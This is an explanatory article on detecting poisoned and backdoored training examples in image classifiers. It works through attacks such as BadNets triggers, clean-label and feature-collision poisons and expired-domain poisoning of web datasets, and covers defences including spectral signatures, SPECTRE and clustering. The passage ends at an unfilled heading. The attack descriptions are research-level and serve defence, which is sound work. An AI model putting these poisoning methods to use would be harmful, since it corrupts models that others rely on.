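# Finding poisoned subpopulations in training data by analysing learned representations

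## Poisoned training data and learned representations

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker changes or adds a small number of training examples so that the trained machine-learning model makes mistakes the attacker has chosen. One defence is to find the poisoned examples in the training set and remove them. Many methods do this using learned representations, the internal values a neural network computes for each example, because poisoned examples may form a group there that is not visible in the raw data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

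### Classifiers, layers and representations

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, written θ. Training uses a training set of $n$ inputs $x_i$, each paired with a label $y_i$, and looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n}$$

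Here $\ell_i(\theta)$, the loss on example $i$, measures how badly the model's output for $x_i$ fits the label $y_i$. Although every example has equal weight in the sum, the usual training method moves the parameters most in response to inputs that the model still gets wrong (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*), so a few such examples can have a large influence.

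A neural network computes its answer in stages, called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before it and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. *BadNets* (Gu et al., 2017) used a digit-reading network that is small enough to follow. An image of 28 × 28 pixels enters as 784 numbers. Two convolutional layers, which slide small pattern filters across the image, reduce it to 32 grids of 4 × 4. The next layer turns these into 512 numbers, and the last layer produces ten probabilities, one per digit.

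Those 512 numbers are the image's representation at that layer, a vector that can also be seen as a point in 512-dimensional space. The last layer can only separate labels with flat boundaries, so training pushes the earlier layers to arrange the points so that flat boundaries are enough, and images with the same label end up near one another. Representation space is also called "feature space" or "latent space". Researchers have some choice about which layer to use. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses the layer just before the output. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses a slightly earlier one and reports that its detector works on many of the later layers.

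### Kinds of poisoning

Some poisoning severely degrades a model's overall performance. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this availability poisoning and notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals it. Poisoning that leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged is harder to detect. The poisoned examples may have wrong labels (dirty-label) or labels that look right to a person (clean-label). The resulting error may occur when an input contains a planted pattern, called a trigger (a backdoor), or on one chosen test input (targeted poisoning).

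Gu and colleagues created the standard example of a dirty-label backdoor. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto photographs of stop signs and labelled these as speed-limit signs. The resulting detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned one, and classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

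A clean-label backdoor, in which poisoned images keep their correct labels, is harder to plant. If the attacker only adds a trigger to bird photographs labelled "bird", the network can classify them by recognising the bird, without learning the trigger. Turner and colleagues found that this simple attack fails, with a success rate above 50% for only one class even at 25% poisoning. They then altered each bird photograph slightly, so that it still looked like a bird but was hard for a network to classify, before adding a small pattern in the corner. A network trained on these photographs relies on the pattern, and at test time it classifies other images as birds when the pattern is added to them.

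Targeted poisoning is trivial for an attacker who controls the labels. To have a particular photograph of a fish classified as a dog, the attacker adds it to the training set with the label "dog", and the network memorises it. Shafahi and colleagues showed that targeted poisoning can also work with correctly labelled images. They imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog, still labelled "dog", until its representation nearly matched that of the chosen fish, a near-match called a feature collision. When the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network, one such image was enough in all 1,099 trials, each with a different dog or fish as its target, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The attacker needs no access to the labelling process and could leave the image on the web for a data collector to pick up.

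Defences have been tested more against some of these kinds of attack than others. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences and found that the vast majority had been tested only against dirty-label attacks in their own evaluations. Over 73% of the defences relied on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class).

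### Getting poison in, and looking for it by eye

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could place images in some large training sets, which had been an open question for some time. The datasets it studied are lists of web addresses with captions, from which each user downloads the images afresh. When a listed domain name expires, whoever buys it can serve new images under the old captions. At July 2023 prices, $60 would have bought a year's control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million images each.

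That share is large enough to matter. On a local copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports that an almost perfect backdoor in CLIP, a type of model that learns from captioned images, requires poisoning 0.01% of the training data. The $60 figure is dated, though. Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the method, and after their warning six of the ten datasets they had examined adopted integrity checks, which let a user verify that a downloaded image is the one originally indexed.

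Nobody can inspect hundreds of millions of images by hand, and for clean-label poisons people can't reliably inspect even a thousand. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *META-SIFT*. They built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% of its images poisoned by a different attack, and hired 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies. Three annotators inspected each set, and no one saw more than one set. They were shown each image with its label and judged whether the image was clean and matched the label.

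The professional annotators found 91.67% of the poisons that changed only the label and 89.2% of those that changed both image and label. For the five attacks that altered the image and kept the label, they flagged less than 14% of the poisoned images. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images, so for these attacks a flag carried little information. The study used a single dataset of very small pictures, and Zeng and colleagues leave open how much higher resolution would help. A perturbation designed to be imperceptible should not become obvious on a larger screen, but the experiment did not test this.

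### From a hidden group to a list of suspects

Tran and colleagues describe the images in a poisoned class as a mixture of two subpopulations, a large clean one and a small corrupted one. The automated search has to separate them without knowing which image belongs to which. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) uses "subpopulation" differently, for a natural group of similar inputs that an attacker wants the model to misclassify. Here, a poisoned subpopulation always means the attacker's own examples.

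Most detectors share a procedure, which Tran and colleagues set out in full:

1. Pass every training image through a network and record its representation.
2. Sort the representations by the label that each image carries. Differences between classes would otherwise drown the difference between clean and poisoned images within one class.
3. Give every image in a class a score for how far it departs from the rest of that class.
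4. Remove the highest-scoring images. The defender has to assume an upper limit ε on the amount of poison, and Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times that limit from each class to leave a margin.
5. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

The detectors differ mainly in the third step, because an image can depart from its class in several ways. The first step determines whether there is anything for the score to detect.

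### Three sources of representations

The network in the first step can be the model trained on the suspect data. Tran and colleagues chose this because a trigger predicts the attacker's label perfectly, so a network that learns to classify the training set will amplify whatever signals the trigger. When they applied the same detector to raw pixels, it found nothing. This approach requires a complete training run on data that may be poisoned. On CIFAR-10 this took Zeng and colleagues 5,411 seconds on one graphics card, about an hour and a half, and the time grows with the dataset. Through the poisoned examples, the attacker also influences the representations that the defender examines.

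A network trained earlier on other, clean data avoids that influence. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) train such a network on CIFAR-100, a separate collection with 100 classes, and use it to examine CIFAR-10 and another image set. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses a ready-made CLIP model as its outside reference, though it compares the model's predictions rather than its representations. Such methods assume that the earlier training data was clean, but Huang and colleagues found an unintended backdoor in a popular open-source CLIP model.

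The remaining option is to train an encoder, a network that outputs only representations, without the suspect labels. It can still train on the suspect images through self-supervised learning, in which the training task is built from the images alone. Wrong labels then cannot affect the representations it learns.

The same poisoned image can have a very different position in the learned representation depending on how the network was trained. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) compared supervised and self-supervised training on the same poisoned data. In the supervised network, poisoned images formed their own cluster, for both a dirty-label and a clean-label backdoor. In the self-supervised network, they lay among images of their true class. A dirty-label poison then has a different label from its neighbours. For example, a stop sign with a yellow square lies among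 stop signs but is labelled "speed limit". *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022) searches for this mismatch. Clean-label poisons don't show it, because they have the same label as the images around them.

A feature-collision attack alters an image so that its representation lies next to the target's in the network used to craft it. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a network on data with one such poison, a frog made to collide with an airplane, the early layers changed so that the poison moved back among the frogs. A defender looking for a frog among the airplanes should therefore use a network that has not yet been trained on the poison. For backdoor triggers, the results of Tran and colleagues suggest using a network that has already been trained on the poisoned data.

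### Measuring a detector

Suppose a CIFAR-10 class holds 5,000 images, of which 250 are poisoned, a poison fraction of 5%. Tran and colleagues found 250 poisons enough to make a network misclassify close to 90% of test images that bore the trigger. Removing 1.5 times the poison fraction means flagging 375 images. Say the detector does fairly well:

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 200 | 50 | 250 |
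| Clean | 175 | 4,575 | 4,750 |
| Total | 375 | 4,625 | 5,000 |

Recall, the share of poisoned images that were flagged, is 200 of 250, or 80%. The false positive rate, the share of clean images that were flagged, is 175 of 4,750, or 3.7%. Precision, the share of flagged images that are poisoned, is 200 of 375, or 53%. Flagging 375 images at random would give an average recall of 7.5% and an average precision of 5%.

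These figures assume that the defender knows which class to clean. Usually the defender does not, so the procedure removes 375 images from each of the ten classes. Recall stays at 80%, but the detector now flags 3,750 images to catch the same 200 poisons, and precision drops to about 5%. That may be acceptable, since roughly 93% of the clean data survives. Han and colleagues set three criteria for a defence: the attack should fail, accuracy should stay close to what clean data would give, and few examples should be wasted. Deleting nearly everything would stop the attack but fail the other two criteria, so recall alone is not enough to judge a defence.

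High recall does not guarantee that the attack fails either. To check, researchers retrain the model and measure the attack success rate. For a backdoor, Turner and colleagues define this as the share of test images from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger is added. If the model classifies 900 of 1,000 triggered airplane images as birds, the rate is 90%. The detector in the table left 50 poisons in place, and Shafahi and colleagues cite an earlier backdoor attack that needed only about 50. Targeted poisoning aims to make the model misclassify a single test image, so each attack either succeeds or fails, and researchers have to repeat it on many targets to obtain a rate. One missed poison can be enough for such an attack, as the experiment on 1,099 dog and fish images showed.

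## Poisons that shift the mean of a class

A poisoned subpopulation can have a different mean representation from the rest of its class. For example, an attacker might add a trigger to airplane photographs and label them "bird". If the network responds strongly to the trigger, their representations all move in roughly the same direction, and their mean ends up some distance from the mean of the real birds. The defender can't compute the two means without knowing which images are poisoned, but the displaced group also stretches the class along the line between the means, which the defender can measure from the representations alone.

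### How a displaced group stretches its class

Let the clean representations in a class have mean $\mu_D$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_D$, and let the poisoned ones have mean $\mu_W$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$. A covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how widely points spread in each direction, and their variance along a unit vector $u$ is $u^\top \Sigma u$. The poisoned representations make up a share ε of the class, and the gap between the means is $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$, with length $\|\Delta\|$.

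The mean of the whole class is the weighted average $\mu_F = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_D + \varepsilon\mu_W$. It lies $\varepsilon\|\Delta\|$ from the clean mean and $(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|$ from the poisoned mean. With 5% poison, the class mean moves by only a twentieth of the distance between those two means. The variance can change much more, because it depends on squared distances.

The spread of a group around a point other than its own mean equals its covariance plus the square of the displacement. Around the class mean, the two groups have these spreads:

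$$\text{clean: } \Sigma_D + \varepsilon^2\,\Delta\Delta^\top \qquad\qquad \text{poisoned: } \Sigma_W + (1-\varepsilon)^2\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

To get the covariance of the class, weight each spread by the group's share and add. The two displacement terms combine neatly, because $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2 = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$:

$$\Sigma_F = \bar\Sigma + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top, \qquad \text{where } \bar\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W$$

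The first term, $\bar\Sigma$, is an average of the spreads within the groups. The second term is nonzero only when the means differ. Along a direction $u$, it adds variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(u\cdot\Delta)^2$, which is largest when $u$ points along the gap between the means and zero when $u$ is perpendicular to it.

Suppose both groups have a variance of 1 in every direction, the poison fraction is 5% and the gap is 11. The second term adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 121, or about 5.7, along the gap. The class therefore has a variance of about 6.7 in that direction and 1 in all others. The direction of greatest variance is the top eigenvector of $\Sigma_F$, and here it points exactly from one mean to the other.

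Real representations spread unevenly, which turns the top eigenvector away from the gap, but only up to a limit. Call the top eigenvector $v$ and suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Along $v$, the variance of the class is at most $\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(v\cdot\Delta)^2$. Along the gap, it is at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$. Since no direction has more variance than $v$, the first quantity must be at least as large as the second, and rearranging gives

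$$(v\cdot\Delta)^2 \;\ge\; \|\Delta\|^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The subtracted term does not depend on the gap, so it matters less as the gap grows, and $v$ turns towards the line between the means.

### How large the gap must be

Tran and colleagues used this to prove a guarantee. They call two groups ε-spectrally separable if some threshold $t$ sorts them along $v$: less than a share ε of the clean points lies farther than $t$ from the class mean, and less than a share ε of the poisons lies nearer. ("Spectral" refers to the spectrum of a matrix, its set of eigenvalues.) Their lemma states that the groups are separable whenever

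$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 5% the gap must be √120σ, or about 11σ. By the inequality above, $v$ is then within 25 degrees of the gap, so the two means are at least 9.9σ apart along $v$. The class mean is 0.5σ from the clean mean and 9.4σ from the poisoned one. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 5% of any group can lie more than 4.47σ from its own mean, whatever its distribution. A threshold about 5σ from the class mean therefore misclassifies at most about 5% of each group, because a clean or poisoned point would have to lie about 4.47σ from its group's mean to cross it.

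The required gap grows quickly as poisons become rarer:

| Poison fraction | Poisons in a class of 5,000 | Gap that the lemma requires |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 7.7σ |
| 5% | 250 | 11σ |
| 1% | 50 | 24σ |
| 0.1% | 5 | 77σ |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which has to hold even for the worst-behaved distributions. In a normal distribution, fewer than one point in 100,000 lies beyond 4.47σ, so a much smaller gap can be enough. Tran and colleagues call the constants somewhat arbitrary.

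The lemma also describes idealised distributions rather than a finite set of images. The version for finite samples replaces the 6 with a 10 and requires on the order of $d\log n/\varepsilon$ images, where $d$ is the length of the representation and $n$ the number of images. For representations of 4,096 numbers and 5% poison, this is roughly 700,000 images per class before multiplying by an unspecified constant, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. So although the lemma explains why the method might work, experiments are needed to show whether it does.

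An attack with fewer poisons needs a stronger trigger, which may limit how far attackers can exploit the dependence on ε. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated that the necessary strength for a linear model grows as $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$, the same rate as the gap in the lemma, so an attacker using a hundredth of the poisons needs ten times the strength. For a model that learns its own features, the strength grows only as $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$, so the same attacker needs about three times the strength. They derived these rates for a single artificial neuron and found the same rates when they fitted it to data modelled on three image collections.

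If the gap in representation space grew no faster than the trigger, a rare poison could remain effective without meeting the lemma's condition. This argument is only suggestive, because Seddik and Seddik measure the trigger in the input, and a trained network may magnify it by an unknown amount in the representation.

### The algorithm

The detector that Tran and colleagues built on the lemma follows the general procedure described earlier. Its own contribution is the score, which it computes separately for each label:

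1. Average the representations $R(x_i)$ of the label's $n$ images to get the class mean $\hat{R}$.
2. Subtract $\hat{R}$ from every representation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $M$, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns.
3. Compute the top right singular vector $v$ of $M$. This is the top eigenvector of the class's covariance matrix, which equals $M^\top M/n$.
4. Give each image the score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R})\cdot v\big)^2$, its squared distance from the class mean along $v$.

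The score uses a square because if $v$ is a top eigenvector then so is $-v$, and the poisons may lie at either end. The defender then removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisons, and retrains. If the assumed maximum is 250, the defender removes 375 images, which will include every poison even if up to 125 clean images score higher than the lowest-scoring poison. Retraining has to start from random parameters because the first network has already learned the backdoor.

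Apart from the two training runs, the only operation that takes much computation is one matrix decomposition per class. Researchers still use the method. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies a version of the score in federated learning, where many participants train one model without sharing their data, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

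### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the detector on a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. Each trigger was a single coloured pixel or a small X or L shape. They took images from one class, such as airplanes, added a trigger, and put 250 or 500 of them into another class, such as birds, alongside its 5,000 clean images.

The lemma helps explain why the detector found nothing in raw pixels. A one-pixel trigger changes 3 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, while ordinary photographs of birds differ from one another in brightness, background and pose across nearly all of them. The gap is small compared with σ, and the scores of clean and poisoned images overlap. They overlapped even when training left out the usual random flips and shifts, which move the trigger around. In the learned representation, the scores separated clearly. Two simpler statistics, the lengths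 of the representation vectors and their positions along a random direction, still overlapped substantially.

The singular values of $M$, listed from largest to smallest, measure the stretching. The square of each one is $n$ times the variance along one direction.

| Class | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, clean | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats with poisoned automobiles | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |
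| Birds, clean | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds with poisoned airplanes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |

In both classes, the poisons add one large value at the top, and the old first and second values move to second and third place almost unchanged. This is expected from the formula for $\Sigma_F$, since its last term adds variance in a single direction.

These figures also give an estimate of the gap. Adding 500 poisons moved the cats' mean by 7.3, which should be one eleventh of the gap, so the gap was about 81. The largest standard deviation among clean cats was 14.4, which puts the gap at about 5.6σ. This is well short of the 8.1σ that the lemma requires for this poison fraction, yet the detector removed all 500 poisons. For the birds, the gap was only about 4σ, and the detector left 7 of 500 poisons.

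One pass removed every poison in nine of the 16 runs in the main set. The worst result was for airplanes labelled as birds, where 57 of 250 poisons were left. By the covariance formula, if the gap was the same as with 500 poisons, 250 poisons would add a variance of about 210, less than the 285 that clean birds already have in their most variable direction. The top eigenvector would then have pointed only partly towards the poisons, which may explain why so many were left.

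Even those 57 were too few to sustain the attack. After retraining, the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned data. In all 16 runs, the final rate was within one percentage point of the clean network's, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%. For one pair of classes the final rate was 8.3%, but a clean network also put 8.0% of triggered images in the same class.

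The attack that left the most poison behind was also the weakest. Tran and colleagues report similar results with other random triggers for runs in which the attack success rate was about 90% or more. The experiments provide less evidence about attackers who accept a lower success rate in return for a fainter signature.

Poisons should be harder to detect in a more varied class, because σ is larger. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets". The detector removed every poison in all eight runs with triggered automobiles labelled as pets, and left at most six with triggered pets labelled as automobiles. These results are encouraging, but merging two labels may not add much spread to the learned representation, because training no longer rewards the network for separating cats from dogs.

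### When natural variation is larger

The detector examines one direction, the top eigenvector, and works only if the poisons determine it. If clean images have variance greater than about $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ in some other direction, the top eigenvector points there instead.

Suppose the clean images in the earlier class, with 5% poison and a gap of 11, also vary naturally from dark to bright backgrounds, with a variance of 100 along that direction and 1 along every other. The poisons still raise the variance along the gap from 1 to 6.7, but this is far below the background variance, so $v$ now points along the background direction. The poisons have ordinary backgrounds and therefore receive ordinary scores. The detector removes the 375 images with the darkest and brightest backgrounds, nearly all of them clean. For the variance along the gap to exceed the background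 variance, the gap would have to be about 46 at 5% poison and about 100 at 1%.

The lemma does not rule this out. Its σ is the standard deviation along the most variable direction, so in this example σ is 10 and the gap is only 1.1σ. But the two groups are 11 standard deviations apart along the direction of the gap, and a detector that used that direction would separate them almost perfectly.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) report in *SPECTRE* that in most of the attacks they tested, the poisons differed from clean images along directions with little variance, and the top eigenvector missed them.

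There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved for linear models with a squared loss that a trigger of given strength does the most damage along the direction in which the data vary least, because the clean data provide little signal there to counteract it. A ResNet trained on two CIFAR-10 classes showed the same pattern. They also found that, when the trigger strength at test time is fixed, strengthening the training trigger raises the attack success rate only up to a point, after which the rate falls. The theory concerns directions in the input data, and a network may rearrange these in its representation. Still, it gives an attacker no reason to push the poisons as far out as possible, or to push them along the direction that the detector measures.

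The detector can also fail because the gap is small. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied it to classes of 800 images that included 100 poisons, a large fraction. The detector was given the class to search and flagged 135 images. It found none of the poisons for most pairs of classes, and almost half in the best case. The paper attributes this to the lack of separation between poisoned and clean images in the representation.

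### SPECTRE: rescaling by the clean spread

In the background example, whitening fixes the problem by dividing the coordinate along each direction by the clean images' standard deviation in that direction. The background direction shrinks by a factor of ten and the others stay the same. The class then has a variance of 1 along the background and 6.7 along the gap, so the top eigenvector again points along the gap between the clean and poisoned images.

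Whitening requires the covariance of the clean images, but the defender has only the mixture of clean and poisoned images. Whitening with the mixture's covariance would give every direction a variance of exactly 1, including the direction of the gap, so no direction would stand out. The defender therefore has to estimate the clean covariance from data that include the poison. SPECTRE, a detector by Hayase and colleagues, does this in four steps.

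**Reducing the dimension.** Reliably estimating a covariance matrix from poisoned data takes on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ images, which is far more than 5,000 when the number of dimensions $d$ is 4,096. SPECTRE therefore first keeps only the $k$ directions in which the class varies most. Too small a $k$ may lose the direction of the gap, while too large a $k$ makes the estimate in the next step unreliable. The detector needed a $k$ of at most 55 for one attack and at least 85 for another.

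**Estimating the clean mean and covariance.** A small share of bad data cannot move a robust estimator's result far. SPECTRE uses a robust estimator from earlier work in statistics, which assumes that clean representations follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions. It computes the covariance and searches for the quadratic function of the coordinates whose variance most exceeds what a Gaussian would produce. It then drops the points with extreme values of that function and repeats the process until no function's variance exceeds the limit. A similar filter estimates the mean.

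**Whitening.** With the estimates $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$, each representation $h_i$, now of length $k$, becomes

$$\tilde{h}_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i - \hat\mu)$$

If the estimates are good, the clean images now have a variance of about 1 in every direction, so any direction with clearly higher variance is suspicious.

**Scoring.** The score must turn these excess variances into one number per image. The squared projection onto the top eigenvector, as in the earlier detector, ignores all other directions. The squared length of $\tilde{h}_i$ treats all directions alike, so one informative direction can drown among dozens of uninformative ones. SPECTRE uses a compromise, the quantum entropy (QUE) score:

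$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde{h}_i^\top Q_\alpha \tilde{h}_i}{\operatorname{tr}(Q_\alpha)}, \qquad Q_\alpha = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right)$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened points, clean and poisoned, $\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2$ is its largest eigenvalue, $I$ is the identity matrix, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The matrix $Q_\alpha$ weights each eigenvector of $\tilde\Sigma$ according to its excess variance. With α = 4, the value used throughout, the top direction has weight $e^4$, about 55, a direction with half as much excess has weight about 7, and one with no excess has weight 1. Setting α to 0 gives the squared length divided by $k$, and letting α grow without limit gives the squared projection.

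Three attacks on CIFAR-10 illustrate the difference. The table shows how many poisons were left after SPECTRE removed 1.5 times their number.

| Attack | Squared length (α = 0) | QUE (α = 4) | Squared projection (α = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 poisons | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two pixels, 250 poisons | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixels, 62 poisons | 22 | 5 | 5 |

The projection does worst against the strongest attack. In that attack, the 500 poisons differ widely from one another, and after whitening, the top eigenvector was 36 degrees away from the line between the means.

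The average QUE score also helps to choose $k$ and to identify the class that the attacker targeted. SPECTRE tries different values of $k$, and for each one whitens the data with the covariance of the images that it would keep. It then selects the $k$ with the highest average score, since a high average means that some images still stand out from the retained ones. This removed 98.2% of the poisons on average, compared with 86.8% for a fixed $k$ of 100 and 98.6% for the best possible choice in each case. Comparing the average scores across classes identified the targeted class for every attack with a success rate above 33%. The defender then needs to clean only that class, which avoids most of the loss of precision that comes from removing images from all ten.

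### How well SPECTRE works

Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with the detector of Tran and colleagues on CIFAR-10, mostly with trucks labelled as deer. They used the one-pixel trigger and a faint wave pattern, and in some attacks they divided the poisons among two or three different pixels. Each poisoned training image has only one of these pixels, and the attacker applies all of them at test time. If the network represents each pixel in its own direction, this splits the extra variance among those directions, so a 10% poison with three pixels stretches the class along each one about as much as a 3.3% poison with one pixel would.

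| Attack | Poisons | Success rate, no defence | Tran and colleagues: poisons removed | Success rate after | SPECTRE: poisons removed | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| Two pixels | 500 | 98.7% | 172 | 91.4% | 495 | 0.0% |
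| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 97.0% | 486 | 0.0% |
| Wave | 250 | 96.1% | 2 | 96.8% | 249 | 0.1% |

In the first three rows, the older detector's performance depends strongly on the poison fraction. It removes nearly all the poisons when there are 500 but none when there are 125, although the attack still works most of the time with 125. In that case the attack's success rate rose after cleaning. The detector had removed only clean images, so the poisons made up a larger share of the class, though some of the rise may be chance because each case was retrained only once. The detector also did much worse with 250 poisons than in any result Tran and colleagues reported for that number, so its performance also varies with the classes and triggers tested.

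SPECTRE also did well against the clean-label backdoor of Turner and colleagues. It removed all 125 poisons for each of three ways of altering the images, while the older detector removed 1, 0 and 28. With only 15 poisons, SPECTRE usually found none, but attacks that small almost never succeeded.

In all these tests, SPECTRE removed 1.5 times as many images as there were poisons. A real defender would not know the number of poisons, but guessing too high appears to be fairly harmless. In the three attacks where Hayase and colleagues varied the number of removed images, nearly all the poisons that SPECTRE could find were among the first images removed, so a higher guess mainly removes more clean images.

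The results were less uniform for other pairs of classes. Hayase and colleagues ran 36 pixel attacks, four on each of nine further pairs. Six of these attacks, all using the three-pixel trigger, still succeeded more than 10% of the time after SPECTRE. In one, SPECTRE removed only one of 125 poisoned images of dogs labelled as cats, and the attack succeeded 66.8% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined. If so, no rescaling at that layer would separate them.

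Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) supplied the proof that SPECTRE originally lacked, in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. They assume that both groups are Gaussian and that the poisons vary less than the clean points in every direction. Their proof requires the gap between the means to exceed a constant times $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon) + \xi}$, where ξ < 1 bounds the variance of the poisons relative to the clean points. Because this gap is measured after whitening, natural variation in unrelated directions no longer makes the poisons harder to detect.

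The required gap also depends far less on ε. When the poison fraction drops from 5% to 0.1%, the gap must grow sevenfold in the lemma of Tran and colleagues, but only by about 50% in this theorem. Part of the improvement comes from the Gaussian assumption, which rules out the long tails that Chebyshev's inequality allows for. The theorem also requires on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ samples. At 5% poison, that is about 20 million even after reduction to 50 dimensions, so neither the theorem nor the earlier lemma covers a class of 5,000 images.

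SPECTRE has been less dependable outside its original test setting. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports tests of it on distilled datasets, which compress a large training set into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE did not separate the poisons from the clean images on CIFAR-10, and its results varied across datasets.

Wang and colleagues found that SPECTRE can fail when a model keeps training on new data. They simulated federated learning in which attackers controlled a share of the participants, and used SPECTRE to filter the contributions in every round. A few poisons got through each round, and over time these were enough to implant the backdoor. With 3% of participants malicious, the attack success rate on handwritten characters eventually approached 100%. To prevent this, they kept SPECTRE as the filter but periodically trained a second model from scratch on the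 filtered data, stopping before it could learn the backdoor from the remaining poisons. On CIFAR-10 with 15% of participants malicious, this lowered the attack success rate from 76% with SPECTRE alone to 1.4%.

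## Poisons that form a cluster of their own

The representations of a poisoned subpopulation can also form a cluster, meaning they lie close together with few others between them and the rest of the class. The detectors of Tran and colleagues and of Hayase and colleagues measure how much the poisons increase the spread of the class's representations. A cluster detector instead identifies a gap, which can exist even when the poisons increase the spread no more than natural variation does.

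### Clusters without a dominant direction

*Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering* (Brubaker and Vempala, 2008) gives a simple example in which points are spread evenly along two vertical bars, at x = −1 and x = 1, each running from y = −√3 to y = √3. The points form two clear groups with an empty strip between them, but their variance is 1 in every direction, so no direction has the greatest variance.

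Conversely, data can have an obvious dominant direction but contain only one group. Photographs of birds, for example, might form one long, unbroken cloud ranging from dark to bright backgrounds.

Most cluster detectors use k-means, which places k centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise the average squared distance from points to their centres. For the bars and two centres, separating left from right gives an average of 1, while separating top from bottom gives 1.25, so the best split is the correct one. If the bars were longer than 4, cutting across both would give the lower average, and k-means would mix the two groups.

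The same calculation shows how k-means can miss rare poisons. K-means looks for the split that most reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centres. Splitting off the poisons reduces it by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$, the same term that stretches the class in the covariance formula. Cutting a bell-shaped class through the middle reduces it by about $0.64\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation along the direction of the cut. For k-means to split off the poisons instead, the gap $\|\Delta\|$ must be at least $3.7\sigma$ at a poison fraction of 5%, $8\sigma$ at 1% and $25\sigma$ at 0.1%. The gaps in the lemma of Tran and colleagues are about three times as large but grow at the same rate as poisons become rarer.

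Brubaker and Vempala recover the gap when all variances are equal by giving more weight to points near the centre. For example, moving every point of the two bars onto a circle around the origin leaves a variance of 0.60 horizontally and 0.40 vertically, so the top eigenvector now points across the gap. Their guarantee for two Gaussian groups depends only on the spread along a separating direction. However, the gap it requires grows with the inverse square of the smaller group's share, so a 1% poison would need at least 25 times the gap of a 5% poison.

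### Activation clustering

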